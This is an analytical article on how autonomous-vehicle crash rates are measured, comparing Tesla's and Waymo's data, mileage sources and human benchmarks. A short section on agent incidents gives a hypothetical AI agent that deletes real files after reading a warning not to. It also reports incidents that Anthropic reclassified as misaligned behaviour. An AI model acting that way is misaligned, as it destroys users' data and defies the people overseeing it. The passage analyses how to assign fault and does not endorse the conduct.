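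Five Tesla robotaxi crashes from December 2025 and January 2026 show how withheld narratives make fault hard to assign. The fields that remained public show that one car hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight, and that two others backed into fixed objects at 1 or 2 mph. The other two crashes involved a bus, with the Tesla stationary, and a heavy truck, with the Tesla moving at 4 mph. The three collisions with fixed objects can fairly be attributed to Tesla's side, though not necessarily to its software. Without a narrative, outsiders can't tell who caused the truck crash, and can say only that the bus driver probably caused the bus crash. The count of crashes attributable to Tesla's side is therefore three to five out of five. EVXL argues that outsiders should assume the worst about a withheld narrative. That may put pressure on a company to publish, but it biases the estimate,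 so reporting the range is better.

Tesla's practice for robotaxis appears to have changed since. *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in the online incident registry The Machine Record, includes a readable account of a September 2026 crash in Dallas. The car drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and a rider reported seeking medical care. In July, Walford (2026) described in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* a Tesla filing that classed a crash as a remote operator collision. In such a case, the remote operator may be at fault rather than the software. The federal data generally can't be used to separate operator fault from software fault because, as Teoh and colleagues point out, it uses one label both for people who steer a car remotely and for people who only advise it.

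Tesla has continued to withhold explanations for crashes involving its driver assistance. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two deaths in crashes where Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with the system engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes another fatal crash in which Tesla confirmed that the system was on but redacted details. That confirmation establishes involvement, but to judge causation, an outsider would need to know what the software did in the last seconds, what warnings it gave, and whether the driver tried to intervene.

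Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to ban redacting whole narratives and to record who or what was driving just before impact. They also want standard codes for damage and crash type, so that reports would depend less on the operator's written description.

### Fault when an agent does harm

Incidents involving AI agents can have more parties to blame than car crashes, and they leave no physical damage to inspect. Suppose a company tests an agent on what should be a copy of a customer's system, but the person who built the test has left the real system connected. The user tells the agent to finish the job whatever happens, and the agent deletes real files after reading a warning not to. The test builder or the user could have prevented the loss by being more careful, the model could have prevented it by heeding the warning, and the developer perhaps could have prevented it by training the model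 better. Each is a cause in the sense that the files would have survived if that one party had acted differently.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given two descriptions of incidents from July 2026 in which its agents took actions the company had not intended. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, which emphasizes how people had set up and run the work. In September it described them as misaligned behavior, meaning that the model itself had acted against its developer's intentions. The two descriptions are compatible, since a faulty setup can create an opportunity that a better-behaved model would not have taken. The revision made Anthropic's own product look worse, which is some evidence that the company was sincere. But it also changed which party a causation rate would attribute the incidents to, months after they happened.

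An invented example shows how large such a shift can be. Suppose a million agent sessions produce 12 incidents. In all 12, the setup gave the agent access it should not have had, and in 9 of them the agent also went past an explicit restriction. If the developer blames the setup whenever it was faulty, the model's at-fault rate is zero. If the developer blames the model whenever the agent went past a restriction, the rate is 9 per million sessions. The involvement rate is 12 per million under either rule.

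A developer could publish that involvement rate and record the contributing facts separately, allowing an incident to have several causes. Two people reading the same transcript could usually agree on whether the agent had been told to stop, whether the user had asked for the action and whether the test was connected to a live system. These facts would serve roughly the same purpose for agent incidents as the point of contact does for car crashes.

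## Where mileage figures come from

An incident rate for driving is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. Companies hold the odometer readings for their vehicles, and US federal rules do not make them report the totals, although many people regard driving as the one use of AI where measuring exposure is a solved problem. NHTSA states that companies covered by the Standing General Order need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so it publishes crash counts without adjusting them for exposure.

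A federal crash count can be turned into a rate only if the company supplies its mileage. IIHS, the insurers' institute behind the study by Teoh and colleagues, gives an example in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers found 159 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 that a human driver would probably have reported to police. Waymo had 89, Cruise 50, Zoox 10 and other companies 10. Only Waymo had published its driverless mileage, so the researchers couldn't calculate rates for the companies behind the other 70 crashes, and those rates could be high or low.

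Manufacturers collect mileage from privately owned cars in different ways. The nonprofit research organization MITRE (2025) pooled data from several manufacturers to study driver assistance. Some mileage came from telemetry, which the car transmits to its maker, and some from dealer visits. The results agreed with earlier studies, so such data can support a comparison of cars with and without a feature. However, a dealership odometer reading gives only the car's total distance, not how much of it the assistance system drove.

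### What Waymo publishes

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Anyone can download these totals, along with the federal report number of every crash in the analysis and the miles driven in each small area of the map. An outsider can therefore look up the crashes in NHTSA's files and recalculate the crash rates.

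The mileage is harder to check. Waymo cites peer review of its methods and an outside audit of its remote-assistance program, but it mentions no audit of its mileage. Teoh and colleagues decided for themselves which crashes to count, then divided by Waymo's published mileage. Their agreement with Waymo's studies is good evidence about the crash counts, but it cannot confirm the miles, because both analyses used the same mileage figures.

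Ride counts allow a rough check of Waymo's mileage. Waymo had driven more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, so it added about 50 million in the next three months, or just under 4 million a week. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February. That works out at no more than about 10 miles per ride, including the empty driving between rides, which is reasonable for a city taxi. The check would expose a tenfold error but not a 20% one, and the ride count also comes from Waymo.

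A small error in mileage would not matter much to Waymo's main result. Its injury-crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The two rates would be equal only if Waymo had driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million. An error that large is very unlikely, but a much smaller one could change the result of a comparison between two robotaxi companies with similar rates.

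Despite the name, rider-only miles include miles with no rider. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos that crashed were empty. Empty cars lower the injury rate because they have nobody inside to injure. Neither Waymo nor the government publishes mileage split by whether a passenger was present. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. That is a good argument that empty cars are not the main reason for the reduction in injury crashes, though they may account for part of it.

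The crashes and miles must also cover the same dates. Waymo's Austin total was 6.34 million miles through September 2025 (Gioino, 2026, *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*). By June 2026 it was 21.1 million. Dividing all the Austin crashes through June 2026 by the September mileage would overstate the crash rate more than threefold.

### Tesla's 14 crashes in Austin

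Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the car. By mid-January 2026 it had 14 reported crashes. Gioino gives the fleet's paid mileage as about 700,000 through November, and the news site Electrek extended this to roughly 800,000 by mid-January, or about one crash per 57,000 miles. Comparing this rate with Tesla's own figure for an average American driver, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, led to headlines that its robotaxis crash four times as often as people.

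The 800,000-mile figure could be too high or too low. It includes only paid miles, but the federal order also covers crashes on unpaid trips, such as a drive to pick up a passenger. Adding the unpaid miles would lower the crash rate.

On the other hand, the 700,000 miles were probably not all in Austin. Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* records that in October 2025 Tesla gave figures of 250,000 miles for Austin and over a million for the San Francisco Bay Area. If the 700,000 miles were all in Austin, the service would have driven 450,000 miles there in under six weeks, after taking four months to drive the first 250,000. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also combines the cities, charting a single total for paid robotaxi miles and listing the Bay Area, where a safety driver sits at the wheel, as part of the service. Crashes there would come under the rules for Level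 2 driver assistance, so the Bay Area may have added miles to the estimate without adding crashes.

The next table shows how the result changes with the mileage. The first row assumes Austin's pace before October continued until mid-January, and the last two add assumed amounts of unpaid driving to Electrek's figure.

| Miles assumed for Austin | Miles per crash | Crash rate relative to one per 229,000 miles |
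|---|---|---|
| 440,000 (Austin's earlier pace) | 31,000 | 7.3 times |
| 700,000 (paid miles through November) | 50,000 | 4.6 times |
| 800,000 (Electrek's estimate) | 57,000 | 4.0 times |
| 1.2 million (one unpaid mile for every two paid) | 86,000 | 2.7 times |
| 1.6 million (one unpaid mile for every paid mile) | 114,000 | 2.0 times |

The fleet would need to have driven 3.2 million miles in Austin to match the human figure, or three unpaid miles for every paid one on Electrek's estimate, which seems unlikely. The paid total is also unclear. Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026) relays a company statement from late January that paid miles had "exceeded 600,000", which would be an odd figure to give if the total had passed 700,000 two months earlier.

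The larger weakness is how the two figures count crashes. The 14 crashes include a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla, and two in which a Tesla backed into an object at 1 or 2 mph. Few people report such bumps in their own cars, so Tesla's figure for minor collisions probably omits many of them. That figure implies 3.5 collisions over 800,000 miles, so the robotaxis would match the human crash rate if only three or four of the 14 crashes met its definition.

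The safety monitors in Tesla's robotaxis may have prevented some crashes, in which case the software alone would have had a higher rate. The data are a reason for concern about the robotaxis, but they do not establish that the cars crash four times as often as human drivers.

### Later figures for Tesla

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July it reported a total of 2.5 million paid miles, 380,000 of them without a monitor in the car (The Standard). Tesla's AI chief said there were "zero notable incidents" in the unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

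The federal reports show several crashes in that period. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts three driverless crashes a month from May to July, or six by the end of June. Both accounts can be true if none of the six was "notable", a word with no standard meaning in crash reporting.

Motorhead, a newsletter by a critic of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes through September and puts driverless mileage at nearly 2 million. That is about one crash per 80,000 miles. Monthly crashes rose from three to nine in August, then fell to six in September, and the newsletter concludes that crashes grew faster than miles.

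If its mileage total and Tesla's July figure count the same kind of mile, they suggest the opposite, that the crash rate fell by roughly half. There would have been six to nine crashes in the first 380,000 miles, or one per 42,000 to 63,000 miles, and 15 to 18 in the next 1.6 million, or one per 90,000 to 110,000. But the first 380,000 are paid miles. If the later total also includes unpaid miles, some or all of the apparent improvement comes from counting them.

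Remote driving creates a similar problem. Motorhead found three crashes since January in which a person was steering the Tesla remotely. To measure the software alone, an analyst would need to remove those crashes and the miles that remote operators drove, but Tesla doesn't report those miles separately in its published total.

The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, was in eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 5 mph, while the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver. A useful crash rate would need separate mileage for passenger service and for testing. Without it, we can't tell from the count whether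 the Cybercab crashes more or less often than Tesla's other robotaxis.

### California's test reports

California went further than the federal government by requiring companies that tested automated cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, or handovers to a human driver. Disengagements per mile is an unreliable way to rank companies, because a company's choice of test roads can determine its place.

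Suppose two companies test identical software for 50,000 miles each. The first company tests on quiet suburban roads, and its drivers take over once every 5,000 miles, or 10 times. The second tests downtown, and its drivers take over once every 500 miles, or 100 times. The second company looks ten times worse, even though it has the same software and may be learning more. A company could also improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the testing more dangerous.

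The mileage figures are also incomplete. Lin and colleagues note that the reports left out some testing outside California, on private roads and in simulation, and that the state set different reporting requirements for testing and for commercial deployment. When a company moves its most reliable cars from testing into paid service, its test record can get worse even as its cars improve.

California has since adopted rules that require more safety reporting than the disengagement system did. Lin and colleagues warn that comparisons across the two periods must allow for the change in what companies report. Analysts cannot simply extend a company's old disengagement trend into the period covered by the new rules.

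### Crashes and crashed vehicles

An analyst can have the right mileage and still divide the wrong count by it. The human rate comparable to a fleet's is crashed vehicles per mile, which is well above crashes per mile. Waymo illustrates the difference with national police-reported crashes in 2022, when Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles.

| What the analyst counts | Number in 2022 | Per million miles | Miles for each one |
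|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 5.93 million | 1.9 | 540,000 |
| Crashed vehicles | 10.53 million | 3.3 | 304,000 |

This mismatch appears to affect the Tesla dispute. Gioino also compares the Austin robotaxis with a human figure of one crash per 500,000 miles, which she attributes to NHTSA, and concludes that Tesla's cars crash at about eight times the human rate. Her human figure is close to the national rate for crashes. At the national rate for crashed vehicles, human drivers would have had 2.6 crashes over 800,000 miles, and Tesla's 14 would be about five times as many. Correcting the unit removes more than a third of the apparent excess, though the difference in crash definitions would remain.

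The distinction also matters when two cars from the same fleet collide. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes in 2023 in which one Cruise car hit another. Each was a single crash with two crashed vehicles, so an analyst who merged all reports of the same crash into one record would undercount the vehicles by one each time.

Companies and reporters often give miles per crash instead of crashes per mile. Both contain the same information, but differences in miles per crash are easy to misread. Waymo quotes an example in which one fleet travels 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another travels 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmark by 250,000 miles, but the first fleet has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

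### Miles, trips, hours and vehicles

Per-mile crash rates are useful for judging how dangerous it is to drive a given distance, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and their own car may care more about the risk per trip. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Grzelewski, says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven trip.

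The reduction in crash risk per trip can differ from the reduction per mile because a robotaxi also drives empty. Suppose a person would drive 4 miles to work, while a robotaxi drives 2 miles to reach them and then the 4 miles to work. If the robotaxi crashes half as often per mile, its 6 miles carry as much risk as 3 miles of human driving. The reduction is 50% per mile but only 25% per trip. Some of the remaining risk falls only on other people, because the passenger is not in the car for the first 2 miles.

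Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% for extra driving to cancel its safety benefit. This understates the increase needed, because at Waymo's reported injury-crash rate, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

Exposure measured in hours includes time when a car is stopped, which mileage leaves out. A car waiting at a light can still be hit, and 28 of the 64 driverless Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were stopped beforehand. A fleet in slow traffic spends more hours on the road for each mile, so it may have more crashes per mile but fewer per hour than a fleet on open roads. Waymo does leave out crashes in which its car was in a valid parking space, because police data treat parked cars as fixed objects.

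The number of vehicles is the weakest of these units. In January 2026, Elon Musk put Tesla's fleet at "well over 500" cars across the Bay Area and Austin and said the number varied with demand and time of day, according to MarketBeat. If a company with 500 cars added 500 more and left them in a depot, its crashes per vehicle would halve even though the number of crashes stayed the same. A robotaxi that drives all day would also have more crashes per vehicle than a private car that is parked most of the day, even if the two were equally safe per mile.

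## Building a matched human benchmark for driverless cars

A robotaxi fleet's crash rate can look good or bad depending on which human drivers it is compared with. Waymo estimates that human drivers on ordinary city streets have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with 2 per million miles would be about average in Phoenix but 70% below the human rate in San Francisco. Lin and colleagues consider studies that divide crashes by miles stronger evidence than bare incident reports, but add that such a study's validity depends on how the researchers built the benchmark.

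No agency publishes a crash rate for human drivers on exactly the streets that robotaxis use, so Waymo's researchers build one from public records. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*.

### From police records to a crash rate

The researchers start with state databases of police-reported crashes. They count the vehicles involved and divide that count by the miles that such vehicles drove in the same period. A human rate that is too high makes the fleet look safer than it is. Crashes missing from the police files have the opposite effect, because they make the human rate too low.

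The human mileage is an estimate. A robotaxi company can read its own odometers, but states calculate total traffic largely by counting vehicles at sample points and multiplying by the length of the road. If a state overestimates the miles by 10%, the human crash rate comes out 9% too low. Collecting more robotaxi miles does not reduce this error, because it comes from the estimate of human mileage.

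Next, the researchers keep only data from the counties where Waymo operates. Dense cities generally have more crashes per mile than the long rural drives included in a national average, so comparing an urban fleet with that average would tend to make the fleet look worse than it is.

Researchers also remove freeway driving from the human data. People crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets, so including it would lower the human crash rate and make a fleet that stays on city streets look worse by comparison. If the fleet used freeways but the human data covered only city streets, the comparison would favor the fleet.

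The human data then has to match Waymo's cars by vehicle type, so the researchers keep only passenger vehicles. They must filter both crashes and miles this way. If they dropped crashed trucks but kept the trucks' miles, the human crash rate would be too low.

For injury crashes, the researchers then apply NHTSA's 32% correction for unreported crashes. If a smaller share goes unreported in Waymo's cities, the corrected human rate is too high and the comparison overstates Waymo's advantage. They don't correct the rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported. Some probably do, so those two comparisons likely understate Waymo's advantage.

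### Reweighting towards the fleet's own streets

A county average treats a quiet suburb and a busy downtown as one place. The last step, from Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divides the county into small map cells and weights each cell's human crash rate by the share of the fleet's miles driven there:

**benchmark = sum over all cells of (fleet's share of miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)**

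In an invented county, people have 10 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. The county average is 3.6. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark reweighted to that mix, which is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6. If the fleet has 2 crashes per million miles, its rate is 44% below the county average and 74% below the reweighted benchmark.

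The adjustment has been large in San Francisco. Waymo first tested driverless cars in parts of the city where people crash less than the county average. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the fleet moved into denser areas after the commercial launch, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to more than 30% above the county average. An unadjusted county benchmark would have made the early fleet look too safe compared with human drivers, and the later fleet not safe enough.

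Waymo added the reweighting to its public results in October 2024 and publishes the human crashes, human miles and Waymo miles for each cell. The method still assumes that the fleet's driving within a cell resembles everyone else's. If Waymo's routing software avoids a cell's most dangerous junction, the benchmark is too high.

The benchmark also doesn't account for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage comes as an annual average, so the researchers cannot match it to the hours Waymo drives. The benchmark would be too low, and so unfair to Waymo, if its taxis drove more at night than the average motorist, and too high if they drove mostly around midday.

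### The study of 56.7 million miles

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 56.7 million rider-only miles through January 2025. All six authors worked for Waymo, and the study appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and compared rates for three outcomes, which were any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. Waymo's overall rate was significantly below the human benchmark for all three.

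The researchers also sorted the crashes into eleven types. Five involve two vehicles: intersection, front-to-rear, sideways, head-on and backing crashes. The other six are pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle, single-vehicle and secondary crashes, and a group for everything else.

Intersection crashes had the largest reduction. The rate ratio was 0.04 for those with an injury (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13) and 0.09 for those that deployed an airbag (0.02 to 0.24). Even the upper ends of these intervals correspond to reductions of 87% and 76%. Injury crashes also fell significantly in the pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle, single-vehicle and secondary-crash categories.

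No crash type was significantly worse for Waymo. That is reassuring for common types, but Waymo could be somewhat worse than human drivers on rare ones without the test detecting it. Head-on crashes are still too rare to judge, even after nearly five times as many miles. Waymo's current data includes 9 that deployed an airbag, against 13 expected from human drivers, which is too small a difference to rule out chance.

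### Results through June 2026

Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58, a 95% reduction. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is based on far more crashes and varies by city.

| City | Injury crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo injury crashes | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Reduction |
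|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 180 | 52 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 553 | 55 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 167 | 58 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Austin | 68 | 11 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 56 | 7 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| All | 1,024 | 183 | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

The crash counts are derived from Waymo's published rates, miles and percentages. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so the headline reduction depends heavily on that city's benchmark. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be 73%.

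San Francisco's human injury-crash benchmark warrants some scrutiny. It is 3.4 times as high as Phoenix's, but the human airbag-crash rate is only 1.5 times as high. The gap may arise because San Francisco has more pedestrians and cyclists, whose injuries seldom set off an airbag. Its police may also be more likely to record minor injuries. The airbag figure is the better one to quote because an airbag either deploys or doesn't, which avoids this uncertainty. Driverless cars' airbag-crash rate is 81% below the human benchmark excluding San Francisco and 82% below including it.

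*From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, extended the human benchmarks to freeways for use in future comparisons, but Waymo's page still compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets only. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It does not make clear whether the 271.3 million miles exclude freeway driving.

If Waymo's figures include freeway driving, the human benchmark is too high for those miles. Suppose a tenth of the miles were on freeways, and people have a third as many injury crashes per mile there (both figures are assumptions). The overall reduction would be 81% instead of 82%. If a fifth of the miles were on freeways, it would be 79%. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark matters more to anyone who wants to know how safe Waymo is on freeways, because that can't be worked out from these figures.

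The results include airport trips. Waymo (2026) said in June that it had kept its safety advantage while adding airport service, merging its Bay Area service zones and collecting enough miles in Atlanta for a comparison. Waymo reported a serious-injury reduction of 92% at 170 million miles and 94% at 220 million, while the injury reduction stayed at 82%.

The cumulative total is weak evidence about airport driving in particular. Each update includes all the earlier miles, so a few months of airport trips could go badly and barely change the total. The published method also has no separate benchmark for airports. It counts the trips towards whichever map cells they pass through, and the average human crash rate in a cell may be a poor guide to the rate on a crowded terminal road.

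### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024 a group of crash researchers met in Washington to agree on how to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The resulting *RAVE Checklist* by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) contains fifteen recommendations for studies that judge automated vehicles by their record on the road. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.

Five recommendations concern the quality of the comparison. Researchers should use comparable crashes and miles for automated vehicles and human drivers. If they cannot remove a bias, they should test its effect or choose the assumption that makes the automated vehicle look worse. They should also prefer outcomes they can measure directly, transform the data only where it helps, and quantify their uncertainty.

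Another five concern openness. A study should cite its data sources, describe both sets of data, describe the fleet, document each step well enough for someone else to repeat it, and state its limitations. The last five concern interpretation. A study should build on earlier research, ask a specific question, draw only conclusions its design supports, be careful about inferring serious crashes from minor ones, and report incidents per mile instead of miles per incident.

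Waymo does well on openness. Besides the downloads, Waymo (2025) publishes a log of changes and mistakes. The log notes, for example, that a column in one file had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, though the published rates were correct. In October 2024 Waymo also began checking crash descriptions for injuries of unknown severity and counting any it found, a change that could only raise its injury rate.

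Waymo has also removed some comparisons. In June 2025 it stopped showing police-reported crashes on its main page because, it said, California's police records miss many crashes without injuries. Three months later it announced that it would end its any-damage comparison, because NHTSA's new reporting rules no longer matched any human data. Both reasons are sound, but the changes removed the two outcomes on which Waymo had looked least impressive. The checklist's advice to justify the choice of analyses is useful in such cases. Waymo explained both changes and kept the police-reported results in its downloads.

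Waymo's published confidence interval for the injury result understates the true uncertainty. It allows for chance in the number of crashes, but not for error in the states' mileage figures or in the 32% correction, which Waymo says is hard to quantify. These errors matter more now that the fleet has driven far enough for chance to play a smaller part.

The description of the fleet also lacks detail, since the results pool every software version used since driverless service began. Waymo replies that pooling is normal in road safety research and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. The second argument was stronger when the data covered 7 million miles than it is at 271 million, at least for injury crashes.

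Waymo's publicity sometimes claims more than the design of the research supports. Its update at 170 million miles compared its cars with human drivers "in the same driving conditions", although the benchmark does not match time of day. Waymo is more careful about deaths. It says it hasn't driven enough miles to test for a difference, and it makes no separate claim about them from its road data.

A good score on the checklist is limited evidence of independence. Four of its fifteen authors worked for Waymo, including the lead author, and Waymo's researchers graded their own 2025 study against it. The group also included people from IIHS, universities, insurers and Waymo's rival Cruise. The recommendations are demanding, but none of them calls for an outsider to check the company's mileage. In their later paper on scientific consensus, Scanlon and colleagues do recommend giving independent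 researchers access to data.

### Company authorship and outside checks

Waymo's employees wrote the benchmark papers, the reweighting method and the crash-rate studies. Waymo defends this work by saying that independent reviewers approved the main papers and that anyone can download the data. Peer reviewers can catch a bad method, but they don't normally check the raw records, so the downloadable data is the stronger defense.

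Outside researchers have checked some of this work. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found a 68% reduction, which is more favorable to Waymo than the 55% reduction in police-reported crashes that Waymo's own staff found in their first study, though the two studies cover different periods. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but Teoh and his colleague Kidd also co-wrote the RAVE checklist.

Jang tests the pattern of crashes without using Waymo's mileage. If a fleet reduces one kind of crash more than the rest, that kind should become a smaller share of its crashes. Waymo's figures through June 2026 imply that intersections account for 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but 8% of Waymo's. Jang's analysis, which covers all driverless operators, also suggests smaller shares for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. It cannot confirm the overall reduction in crashes, because a share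 also falls when other kinds of crash become more common.

Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, has praised Waymo's methods and the consistency of its results between cities. Her comment appeared in Waymo's own announcement, and she is another co-author of the checklist. It is an informed opinion rather than a re-analysis. As a more demanding check, an outside team could rebuild the human rate from the state records, cell by cell. Waymo has published most of the information needed to do this.

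### Which human drivers?

The benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. A critic can fairly say that a robotaxi should be compared with a careful driver, since few passengers would knowingly get into a car with a drunk one. Waymo replies that its research measures the effect of adding its cars to existing traffic, which includes bad drivers. It has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver only in its work on collision avoidance, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

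Both comparisons are legitimate. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis should care about existing traffic, while a sober person choosing between driving and taking a Waymo needs the human rate without dangerous drivers. For a rough estimate using invented figures, suppose dangerous drivers account for 5% of miles and 30% of the vehicles in injury crashes. Removing them would lower the human rate from 3.77 to 2.78, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 76%. The effect is modest partly because crashes in which dangerous drivers hit careful ones still count in the careful drivers' rate.

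Professional drivers might be an even fairer match, since they do the same work on the same streets. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and miles for taxis or ride-hailing across the range of outcomes it studies. However, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) uses figures for crashes of any severity in San Francisco from reports that Uber files with a state regulator. Human Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's early driverless service had 14.1.

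On those numbers, Waymo was only 9% better. But Waymo's figure came from about 14 crashes over about a million miles, and Uber probably never hears about many of the scrapes that a Waymo's sensors would record. The camera-based study of ride-hailing drivers in the same city found 64.9 crashes per million miles, which would make Waymo 78% better. The two estimates for human drivers differ by a factor of four, so the comparison with professionals is unsettled. Neither estimate covers injury crashes separately, so neither contradicts Waymo's main result.

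CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's figures might be less impressive against new cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo points to its insurance study with Swiss Re, in which the reductions in claims hardly changed when the comparison was with human drivers in newer cars. Those results imply that the newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer claims, which is a real difference but much smaller than Waymo's advantage.

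Two objections concern data missing on Waymo's side. Waymo's airbag results largely answer the objection about empty trips. The other objection is that staff can advise a car remotely in ambiguous situations. Waymo regards this help as part of the service and cites an outside audit of the program. A crash rate that includes remote help is the relevant one for passengers and pedestrians, but it is less informative about the software alone, and none of Waymo's downloadable files shows how often its cars request help.

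The next table combines the objections that can be quantified. It starts with Waymo's published injury benchmark and adds one change at a time, each in favor of human drivers.

| Change, added to those above it | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.77 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported injuries | 2.56 | 74% |
| No reweighting, if it raised the rate by 30% in every city | 1.97 | 66% |
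| Dangerous drivers removed, using the invented shares above | 1.45 | 54% |
| Newer cars only, if they have a fifth fewer crashes | 1.16 | 42% |

This is harsher than the evidence warrants. Waymo's count includes injuries that police never recorded, for instance, so the human rate needs some correction for them. Even so, Waymo would have 42% fewer injury crashes. The two rates would be equal only if the human benchmark were more than five times too high.

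## How unlike roads, cars and drivers distort a comparison

Waymo's researchers match their human benchmark to the cities, streets and vehicle types of Waymo's own fleet. Tesla does far less matching when it compares Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its driver-assistance system, with the average US driver. In November 2025 it claimed that cars using the system on non-highway roads travel about 2.9 million miles per major collision, against 505,000 for US drivers. That would be 83% fewer collisions per mile. A collision counts as major if an airbag or similar restraint deployed, and the five-second rule applies.

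### Tesla's claim and how it has changed

Tesla's earlier reports centered on Autopilot, an older system meant for highways. For the third quarter of 2024, the company claimed 7.08 million miles per crash on Autopilot, more than 10 times the 670,000 miles per crash for the country as a whole, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*.

Tesla's November 2025 report was more detailed, and came a few weeks after Waymo's co-chief executive had called on companies to release more data (O'Kane, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, 2025). Tesla now left out Autopilot and separated highways from other roads. Across all roads it counted 715 major collisions in over 3.6 billion miles, or one per 5 million (Tesla North, *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims*, 2025), and advertised "7x fewer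 major collisions". The distance per collision rose to 5.3 million miles in February 2026 (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*) and 5.5 million in July (IT之家, *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据*, 2026). By November 2026 Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions, Motorhead reports.

The US figure in the comparison, built on the federal tow-away sample, is partly estimated. The federal sources don't separate highways from other roads in a way that fits Tesla's data, so Tesla uses the split from manual driving of its own cars. This assumes that other Americans do the same share of their driving on highways as Tesla owners, about 46%. If the true share is 30%, the US figure rises from 505,000 miles to about 580,000, and the ratio drops from 5.7 to 5.0.

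Tesla estimates the US rate of minor collisions in the same way, from the ratio of minor to major collisions among hand-driven Teslas. Reporters judged the Austin robotaxis against the resulting estimate of one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which isn't based on a count of minor collisions nationwide.

Tesla also lists sample size and the mix of vehicles as possible sources of error in its US average. It still calls the safety gain "clear and undeniable", based on the comparison with manually driven Teslas.

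### Highways and city streets

Highways have fewer crashes per mile, so a group that drives on them more will have a lower overall crash rate even if its driving is no better. Confounding occurs when a difference between two groups, such as the roads they use, changes their rates and an analyst mistakes that change for the effect of the system.

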